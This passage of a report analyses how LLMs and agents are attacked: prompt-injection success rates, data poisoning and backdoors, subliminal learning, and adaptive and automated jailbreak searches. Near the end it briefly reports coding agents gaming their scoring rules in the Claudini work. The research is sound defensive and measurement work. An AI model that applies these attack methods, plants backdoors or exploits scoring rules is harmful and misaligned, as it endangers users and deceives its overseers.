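| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeed 0.4% of the time on a single attempt and about 4.8% of the time within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 15-attempt rate would be 5.8%, so the measured growth is only a little slower. In Anthropic's comparison, the most resistant model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the rest reached between 24% and 53%.

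OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports 8.5% within 15 attempts for that model on a nearly identical set of attacks, and 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

These rates can be compared only within one edition of the test. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in July, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Opus 5. Both rates were higher by September, probably in large part because Gray Swan had added harder attacks.

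The single-attempt rate is the right measure when an attacker sends the same text to many people. If a thousand assistants running Opus 5 each read one planted email, about four would follow its instructions on average, compared with one if they ran Fable 5.1. Using the rate within 15 attempts would greatly overstate the number of victims, because each assistant reads only one email.

The average can still mislead, because the thousand outcomes are not independent. Suppose that 0.8% of emails work on Opus 5 half the time and the rest never work. The single-attempt rate is again 0.4%, but an attacker who sends one email to a thousand inboxes will usually fail in all of them, and about once in 125 campaigns will succeed in about 500. An attacker who can try many different emails will get close to the average. A company whose employees all use the same assistant therefore faces a small chance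 of a very large loss.

The success rate within k attempts matters when an attacker keeps trying the same target, for example by sending one executive a different email every day. It also applies to someone who practises on their own copy of a product until an attack works. But the 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test are ready-made attacks, so the result doesn't account for what an attacker would learn by watching the agent. Measuring the risk from someone who practises requires a test with more attempts, in which the attacker can adapt.

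VentureBeat reports such figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all attempts on the same model failed. The email assistant that, as Willison noted, withstood 6,000 attempts also used this model. A single injection success rate for a model can therefore be very misleading, because the rate depends so much on what the agent is doing and how it receives the planted text.

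### When the model changes mid-task

An attacker who knows which product the victim uses may still not know which model will answer. Like Fable 5, Anthropic's newer models pass blocked requests, including some for ordinary programming, to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic measured the effect with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan built and trained on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then gave Shade 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer models. In the Fable 5.1 test, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and Shade succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. However, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in that test. No attack worked in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. If those requests were typical, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 alone is below about 0.8%, with 95% confidence.

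So a safeguard against one kind of misuse had made the product more vulnerable to another. In the same tests, Opus 5's rate in coding was 2.68%, compared with 0.56% in its July system card. These tests were the first to include the switches between models, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5.

The switch did no measurable harm on Gray Swan's fixed collection of attacks, where Fable 5.1 and its substitute both failed less than 0.1% of the time. The difference may be that Shade had practised on older Claude models, which left it better prepared for Opus 4.8. If so, months of practice on an old model could still help an attacker after the company released a new one.

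Anthropic also has probes that inspect what an agent reads before the model acts on it. They reduced Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%, and the number of scenarios it broke from 31 to 18. Since Shade had trained on these same scenarios, real attackers would probably succeed less often.

### Tests that disagree

OpenAI runs its own tests with GPT-Red, an AI model it trained to find attacks. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, so about one in 480 succeeded, compared with about one in 27 against GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted 96.23%. On Gray Swan's collection, the 8.5% success rate within 15 attempts implies that a single attempt works at least 0.6% of the time, or about one in 170. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so their resistance to it is weaker evidence of how well they would resist other attackers.

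The two tests can rank models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's results for three versions of GPT-5.6, and Schneier reports Gray Swan's.

| Model | OpenAI's test, average success rate | Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

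Sol was the easiest of the three to attack in OpenAI's test and the hardest in Gray Swan's. A company choosing among the three would need to know which test better resembles the attacks it will face, but it can't learn that from either test.

Some developers have published much less. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared the documents released with leading models and found that Google's reported no results for injection, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reported a single score on known attacks. Outside tests show that Google's models have improved. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Of the two, only Gemini 2.5 Pro had been a target in the contest, so some of the attacks were fitted to it and the real improvement may be smaller.

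### Injections found in use

How often an agent is hijacked also depends on how often it encounters an injection. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents a day, one document in 100,000 contains an injection, and 0.4% of injections work. It would be hijacked about once in seven years. If one document in 1,000 contained an injection, it would be hijacked about every 25 days. The contests and system cards measure only the share of injections that work. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's figures, for example, are not the probability of a real breach.

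In early 2025, some academic papers turned out to contain hidden text telling AI reviewers to give a favourable review. Job applicants have hidden white text on a white background in their résumés to get screening software to rate them higher. These attempts take little skill and don't require knowing which model will read the text. Applicants also have the unusual advantage of being fairly sure that an employer's software will read the résumé. But an applicant who gets an interview can't tell whether the hidden text helped.

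Researchers have carried out more sophisticated attacks on real products. In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a document could change what Google's Gemini remembered about a user in later conversations. Google rated the risk as low, partly because the attack needed the user to take part and Gemini notified users when it updated its memory.

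In June 2025, the security company Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. A specially written email could make Copilot reveal confidential information without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft had fixed the flaw the month before and knew of no customers harmed by it.

This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Dziemian and colleagues required attackers to hide what the agent had done, and the attackers still succeeded more than 8,000 times. A victim of a similar real attack might have no reason to report anything. Failed injections are just as hard to count, because an agent that ignores the instructions planted in a page causes no incident. Résumés and academic papers may be prominent among the known cases partly because people can find hidden text by inspecting the document, even if no AI system ever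 obeyed it.

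## Poisoned training data: one attempt, made before the model exists

Text planted on a web page can also affect models that don't exist yet. AI companies train language models on huge collections of public web pages, so anyone who publishes a page may be adding to a future model's training data. In data poisoning, an attacker does this deliberately to change how the model behaves.

The attacker gets even less feedback than someone who hides instructions for an AI agent. They don't know which companies will collect the page, whether it will pass their filters, or how the resulting models will be trained. They may wait many months for a model's release. A few queries will then show whether the attack worked, but if it failed, the attacker can't tell at which stage, and another attempt means waiting for another model.

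The attacker also has some advantages. They send the target model no queries while preparing the attack, so its developer has no account to ban. The same pages can also end up in several companies' training data without extra work by the attacker.

### 250 documents at every size

Much of the research is about backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, a phrase the attacker chose, and then does what the attacker wanted. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so a developer can test the model thoroughly without finding the backdoor.

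In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment of this kind up to then, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They trained the other half, all at the two smallest sizes, on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. Anthropic says the team chose this fairly harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training.

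With 100 documents the attack failed, and with 250 it worked at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model their share of the training data was

250 × 1,680 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%,

or about one token in 620,000.

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The table compares the number of documents in that share with the number that was enough for the attack to work.

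| Parameters | Training data (tokens) | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Documents that were enough | Their actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 250 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 250 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 250 | 0.00016% |

An attacker needs the same 250 documents whatever the model's size, so larger models are no better protected. If the number grew in proportion to size, the largest model here would take 22 times as many documents as the smallest, and a leading model would take millions. Large models are even easier to poison in one respect, because their developers collect more of the web and so give an attacker more places to plant the documents.

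Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. But dilution seems to matter little even when model size stays the same. It took about the same number of poisoned documents to backdoor models with 600 million parameters whether they were trained on half or double the usual amount of clean text. The clean text probably does little to undo the backdoor because it never contains the trigger.

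Nobody has shown that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant far above 13 billion parameters. If it does, an attacker can test the attack on a small model and learn roughly how many documents it would take to poison a large one. A 1.3-billion-parameter model in another poisoning study took about nine hours to train on four machines. With eight processors per machine at $2 an hour each, that would cost about $580.

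Anthropic argues that the result helps attackers less than it might seem, because their main difficulty has always been getting their own text into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

### The price of part of a dataset

Attackers could cheaply insert data into some public datasets. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined image collections that their owners publish as lists of web addresses with captions. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can choose what later users download from it.

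The researchers calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of roughly 400 million and 750 million images. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images at 0.15 cents each. When they poisoned 1,000 images in their own copy, or 0.00025% of the collection, a model trained on it gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. They also bought a few expired domains and counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

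Wikipedia had a different weakness. Its editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the site, and an attacker could predict when each article would be copied and edit it just before. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in the English copy, assuming Wikipedia didn't block the attacker's accounts or limit their edits.

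After the researchers warned them, the owners of six of the ten affected image datasets published a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file does. The most popular download tool gained an option to check these hashes. The check stops the attack, but it also rejects images that someone has only resized. Of 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were unchanged. Three large datasets released after the warning came without hashes. The researchers also warned Wikipedia and suggested copying articles in random order or holding each copy back until editors had reviewed recent changes.

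Hashes can't protect a general crawl of the web, because pages often change for legitimate reasons and nobody has a trusted original to compare them with.

### Getting past the filters

Developers discard much of what their crawlers collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on someone else's web page would reach the training data. They simulated the comments instead of posting them. Of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters then kept 5.5% of those. The chance for a random page is therefore

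0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Most of those pages have no comments, though, so an attacker who skipped them would have to post only about 6,300 times.

Both numbers are probably too low. Real websites have moderators and spam filters, which the simulation left out. The planted texts also averaged only 38 words, so 250 of them would contain far less poison than the documents in the October 2025 experiment. The estimate relies on one developer's published filters, and other developers may use stricter ones. Graf and colleagues also found that advertisements are useless to an attacker because their content never reaches the extracted text.

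Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. The gibberish poison that Souly and colleagues used may therefore be among the easiest kinds to remove.

Opponents of AI already run tools that feed bad text to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 564 distinct documents from three sites that do this in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. All but 14 came from sites built mainly to waste crawlers' time. One page of that kind, from 2025, also got into FineWeb, a public training dataset.

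The other 14 documents came from Poison Fountain, a service that generates plausible text and code with deliberate errors. Zhang and colleagues ran a larger sample of its code through a public set of filters for training data. The filters passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real code, even though about two-thirds of the samples the team checked by hand were defective. Filters like these check a document's form, not whether it is correct. Fourteen documents with assorted errors are unlikely to plant a backdoor, but they show that text from a hostile website can reach a public archive.

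### Surviving later training

After a model has learned from web text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive this further training, but they found that more training on clean web text slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether poisoning survives later training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises earlier work in which poisoning 0.1% of the web text had effects that outlasted later training for three of four aims: producing gibberish, spreading false beliefs and revealing prompts. The effects persisted less well for the fourth aim, jailbreaking. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences deactivated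 a backdoor planted in the stage just before.

Studies disagree about whether larger models keep more of the poison's effect. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. With 0.1% poison, the preference rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest model (65 million parameters) and the largest (1.3 billion). After clean fine-tuning, the small model kept 7.4 points of that increase and the large one kept 2.6.

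*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with a backdoor. After several stages of clean training, the backdoor worked on 13.1% of test requests in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. Later training may weaken a general bias because it changes how the model answers many kinds of questions, but leave a backdoor intact if its trigger never comes up. That can't be the whole explanation, since clean training deactivated the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning*. All these models are far smaller than the leading ones.

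### Doing worse than gibberish

Hu and colleagues' backdoor made an AI agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice on the user's computer, which is much more dangerous than producing gibberish. The attacker in this experiment knew nothing about the model's design or later training. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

But the 92.7% success rate required poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, or roughly 500,000 documents. Graf and colleagues estimate a 0.13% chance of success per web page, so an attacker would have to try about 380 million pages. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single training run with a different trigger, which was much weaker and worked on only 10.5% of requests even when 0.1% of the dataset was poisoned. So nobody has yet shown that 250 documents are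 enough to make an agent do something this harmful.

A request also counts as a success in these percentages if the backdoor worked at least once in 32 tries, so the success rate per try could be as low as 2.9% for the strongest result. That may be enough for an attacker if many people use the agent and the trigger comes up often.

The model also has to read the trigger. In the strongest result, the trigger was text that would occur naturally in the target organisation's files, so the attacker would have nothing more to do. The weaker trigger was an unusual string that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, which involves the same difficulties as indirect prompt injection. Whatever the trigger, a developer can still check commands before the agent runs them and block the dangerous ones.

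An attacker who can reach the later stages of training may need far less poisoned data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor that made them answer harmful requests. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But developers usually select fine-tuning data privately, so the attacker would need access such as a job with a contractor that supplies it.

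### When the attacker must know the model

None of these attacks depends on knowing the particular model, but subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025, usually does. In their main experiment, they told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no apparent connection to owls. This works mainly when the teacher and student start from the same weights, which is a much stricter condition than the similarity between models that helps jailbreaks transfer.

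Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. Let h(x) be the numbers inside the model as it processes a prompt x. The instruction to love owls shifts these numbers, on average, by

v = average of [h(x with the instruction) − h(x with a neutral one)].

Training on the teacher's output shifts the student in nearly the same direction. When the team removed v from the teacher while it generated the sequences, the student acquired almost none of the preference. A different model represents the same preference with a different direction, so training on the sequences doesn't make it prefer owls.

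The attacker may need to know more than the starting model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect appears when the student's developer uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that trains a small add-on, but disappears when the developer adjusts all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that it is typically absent when all the weights change. The standing instructions matter too. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named the wolf as its favourite animal about 50% of the time with the instructions used in training and 13% of the time without them, compared with 9% before any training.

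An attacker can meet these conditions without reading the model's weights, because the teacher only has to write text. They do need to use the same model as the victim. They could generate data with an open-weight model and publish it for others who fine-tune that model. But the model has to exist already, so this attack can't target an unknown future one.

Subliminal learning can also pass on traits more harmful than a love of owls. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that it passed on a backdoor and a tendency to hack, though the result was sensitive to the exact set-up.

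A modified version may not require any knowledge of the model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* an attack that works whichever model produced the data and whichever model trains on it. It still worked against 11 defences that filter or change the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They recommend that developers also examine the trained model, since even someone who knew exactly how the poison got into the data couldn't filter it out.

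## Tailoring an attack to each defence, by people and by AI agents

A target can look secure because nobody has yet tailored an attack to its defence. FAR.AI's prices, for example, come only from static attacks, but an attacker who needs to break one specific target can tailor the attack to it. Until recently, this tailoring took skilled people a long time, so many weak defences never faced it. AI models can now do much of this work.

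### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Three of the defences add protective instructions to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, and four put a separate detector around the model. The other two run a check that their designers assume attackers don't know about.

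The table shows how seven of the defences performed on a simulated office agent that reads planted text. The static attack is a standard template that comes with the test. The adaptive attack is an automated search with up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Median queries per success, GPT-5 Mini |
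|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 110 |

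The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, while the search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios. Someone who tested any of these defences on that model with the static attack would have measured a 0% success rate and might have credited the defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON stopped the static attack completely, but the search still succeeded most of the time.

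The other five defences did no better. Static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore planted instructions, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Adaptive attacks on three more defences succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. Against the last, Data Sentinel, the attacker got the model to do a different task from the one the user had set, and the model did it about as accurately as an undefended model would.

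A static test measures how well a defence stops attacks that are already known. Developers often build the defence using the same attacks or similar ones, so a good score is almost guaranteed. A real attacker can also use attacks that aren't in any public collection.

In 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reported breaking 13 defences for image classifiers. Their designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but not thoroughly enough. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, so an attacker would have needed an expert's work for each new defence.

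### How much protection was left

On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting and PIGuard each cut the search's success rate from 75% to just under 50%. Part of this drop may be chance, because the team ran the search only once per scenario and results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would succeed against GPT-5 Mini in most scenarios too. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

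When the search succeeded, it usually needed few queries. At 5 cents each, the median of 110 queries for MELON on GPT-5 Mini would cost $5.50. If each query also carried a 10% chance of losing a $20 account, a success would cost about $225, roughly double the $119 for the undefended model. These figures exclude the cost of the attacker's own language model and the scenarios where the search failed.

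The attackers also had advantages that a real attacker might lack. They had plenty of computing power, and they could see a detector's confidence score when they attacked it. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not what resources that would take.

They also measured how much it helps an attacker to know how the MELON defence works. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% with full knowledge of its design. Keeping the design secret would have stopped about a fifth of the attacks that otherwise worked.

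The team left out one family of defences because most of the test attacks were certain to fail against it. In these designs, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so planted instructions can't add new ones. This works only for tasks that the agent can plan in advance, so it can't protect a user who asks an agent to read an email and do whatever it requests. For tasks that can be planned this way, limiting what the agent can do seems much more promising than trying to recognise every attack.

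### People compared with automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred attempted each scenario, while the search had one run. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. In 2025, an automated search was already about as good as a strong individual contestant, but not as good as all the contestants combined.

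The participants didn't know which defences, if any, were in place. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. If each submission cost $2.05, including the risk of losing a $20 account, a success would cost about $18 without MELON and about $510 with it. So a defence that somebody can always break may still be worth having if failed attempts are expensive.

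Other defences seemed to make attacks more likely to succeed. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the success rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting. One possible reason is that participants reused attacks that had already worked on the undefended version. The contest also paid for the shortest successful attack, so people kept resubmitting attacks after they had succeeded. The success rates per submission are therefore only a rough guide to how hard each defence was to break.

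### Reasoning models as attackers

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested whether a model could carry out an entire attack after one set of instructions. The attackers were four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each held unsupervised ten-turn conversations with nine target models and tried to get help with 70 harmful requests.

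The paper's headline success rate is 97.14% (68 of 70 requests), which counts a request as a success if any of the four attackers got a fully harmful answer from any of the nine targets. The results for individual targets are more informative, because the headline rate gives each request 36 chances to succeed.

| Target model | Requests broken by at least one attacker |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
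| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Claude 4 Sonnet gave two answers out of 70, but an attacker who would accept an answer from any model could get nearly all of them. All of these models are now old.

The attackers differed just as much. DeepSeek-R1 broke 90% of the requests on at least one target, while Qwen3 broke only 13%, largely because its messages kept revealing its goal to the target. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes identified what it had obtained as harmful and refused to continue. Developers can evidently train a model to resist being used as an attacker, although anyone who downloads an open-weight model may be able to remove that training.

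The attack needed a little human labour, which had to be done only once for all nine targets. The researchers tested their instructions extensively beforehand, and the attacking models mostly used persuasion strategies listed in those instructions. The attacking model's reasoning ability also seems to matter. When the researchers gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, only four of the targets' 900 replies were fully harmful. This is a single comparison, so other non-reasoning models might do better.

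Defenders can also see failed attempts at persuasion. Claude 4 Sonnet refused in about 50% of its replies and DeepSeek-V3 in about 4%. The next table shows how these refusal rates would affect attackers if both services banned an account after ten refusals.

| | Claude 4 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations (four attackers, 70 requests) | 280 | 280 |
| Refusals | about 1,400 | about 120 |
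| Accounts lost | 140 | 12 |
| Requests broken | 2 | 63 |
| Account cost per broken request, at $20 each | $1,400 | about $4 |
| Account cost per broken request, at 15 cents each | about $10 | about 3 cents |

A model that refuses more often is therefore doubly expensive to attack, because the attacker succeeds less and loses more accounts.

Hagendorff and colleagues also tested a simple defence, a fixed reminder added to every message the target received. In a test with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and ten of the requests, only five of 900 messages led to a fully harmful answer. But nobody had tailored the attacker's instructions to the reminder, so this result has the same weakness as those Nasr and colleagues criticised. Hagendorff's team also didn't measure whether the reminder made the models less helpful.

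Success rates like these depend on an automated judge, which can count failed attacks as successes. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* compared such judges with human judges and found that the automated ones overstated success by up to 213%. In the worst case, a reported rate of 60% would mean a real rate of about 19%.

The same paper trains an attacking model that adapts to the target and can then be used on other models and requests. The paper allows each method 512 answers from the target per request. At 5 cents per answer, 512 answers would cost about $26. If each answer also carried a 10% chance of losing a $20 account, the expected cost would be about $1,050. The paper's stated reason for automating the work is that attacks designed by hand for one defence take too much labour to repeat for every target.

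### Agents that write better attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) uses AI coding agents to write and test programs that search for attacks, whereas in the work by Hagendorff and colleagues the AI model carries out the attack itself. *Claudini* gave the agents a library of 33 published methods with their results, and let them propose, run and revise new methods. All the methods need white-box access.

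One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that companies can use as a safeguard classifier. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best published method got past it 47.5% of the time. Two independent runs with Claude Opus 4.6 produced algorithms that succeeded 75% and 80% of the time. The team picked the best algorithm from each run by its score on these same 40 requests, which probably inflates the results a little, but it chose the best published method the same way.

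The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. The team scored each algorithm by how far its attacks remained from forcing a chosen output, so lower scores are better. Opus 4.6 scored 0.12 with the full library, but 2.12 with only one old method and internet access. Ordinary automatic tuning of the published methods scored 1.41, which is better than Opus 4.6 did without the library. GPT-5.5 scored 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it. Most of the improvement came from combining and adjusting known ideas, and new ideas were rare.

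That makes the result only slightly less worrying, because any attacker can collect the published work in the library. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 also did about as well as Opus 4.6, so attackers don't depend on one company's model.

The agents still needed some supervision. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that earned a good score without improving the attack, and the researchers told it to stop. In another run, GPT-5.5 looked at a competing agent's work and tried to build on it, so the researchers rewound the run. Once Opus 4.6 had run out of real improvements, it began to exploit the scoring rules.

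The algorithms carried over well to other models. The agents developed one set on three small models, using random text as the goal. The team then used this set against Meta-SecAlign-70B, where the best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published method after tuning. Each attack only had to make the model print one chosen word, which is much easier than getting a long, useful answer.

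Only the algorithm carried over, so the attacker still has to compute each attack using the target's own weights. *Claudini* therefore gives no direct way to attack a closed model. But a company that protects a closed model with an open-weight classifier gives attackers white-box access to the classifier, if they can find out which one it uses and with what settings.

Computing an attack is cheap. The budget was 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations for each attack on the safeguard model and 10^18 for each on Meta-SecAlign-70B. If a rented processor performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour, an attack on the safeguard model takes about 13 minutes and costs about 40 cents, and one on Meta-SecAlign-70B takes about 42 minutes and costs about $1.40. An attacker who uses the published algorithms doesn't have to pay for the agents that found them, because the team released its code.

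### Developers that search first

A developer can run the same kind of search before attackers do, and with better access to the model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company built to test its browser agent. After each attempt, the attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders never see. It found kinds of attack that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, including some that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all users. The company says prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and that it aims to make attacks more difficult and costly.

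GPT-Red, the automated attacker OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much larger effort. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training it against many defending models that were learning at the same time. The researchers call this the largest documented training run for the safety of language models. GPT-Red reliably breaks OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5 and finds more successful attacks than human testers do. Nine months earlier, the crowd in Nasr and colleagues' contest had clearly beaten automated search. The two tests aren't directly comparable, and few attackers could pay for a training run this large, but people no longer seem to have a reliable advantage over automated attackers.

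OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier, on OpenAI's own test of direct prompt injection. But on the attacks that Gray Swan collected from its contests, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 20% of the time within 15 attempts in July. Training against one attacker, even a very good one, doesn't protect a model equally well from others.

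OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 processor-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, according to its system card, and said it would continue after release. At $1 an hour, that would cost more than $700,000, over 3,000 times the $210 cost of AISI's automated attack on GPT-5's input classifier. The developer has to find nearly every weakness because an attacker needs only one. Despite OpenAI's search, researchers reported a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol for cyberattacks that summer.

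A developer also has to run the search on the whole product and repeat it whenever a part changes. Attacking only Anthropic's new models could hardly have revealed that the older model behind them made the company's coding agent easier to hijack.

### The costs that automation lowers

An automated search, like AISI's, costs a lot to build but little to run on each further target. Let A be the cost of building the search, r the cost of running it on one target, L the number of accounts lost on each target, and a the price of an account. Attacking M targets then costs about

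A + M(r + La).

The table uses invented figures for 20 targets. The expert spends 30 hours on each target at $100 an hour. The search needs no expert once it is built, but it sends many more queries and so loses ten times as many accounts.

| Method | Cost to build | Running cost per target | Accounts lost per target | Total at $20 an account | Total at 15 cents an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
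| Expert | none | $3,000 | 10 | $64,000 | about $60,000 |
| Automated search | $20,000 | $500 | 100 | $70,000 | $30,300 |
| Same search, running cost cut by 90% | $20,000 | $50 | 100 | $61,000 | $21,300 |

The search halves the total cost if accounts cost 15 cents each, but saves nothing at first if they cost $20. At that higher price, even a 90% cut in running costs lowers the total by only 13%. Better AI will probably keep reducing A and r, but it does not make verified accounts cheaper. As the other costs fall, a closed model's protection will depend more on the price of a verified account. Attackers don't need an account to use an open-weight model, so they avoid this cost.

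Attackers can also try to reduce L by doing most of the search on a surrogate model, or by sending extra ordinary queries to avoid flags, as with image filters. Sending extra queries becomes more attractive as ordinary queries get cheaper.

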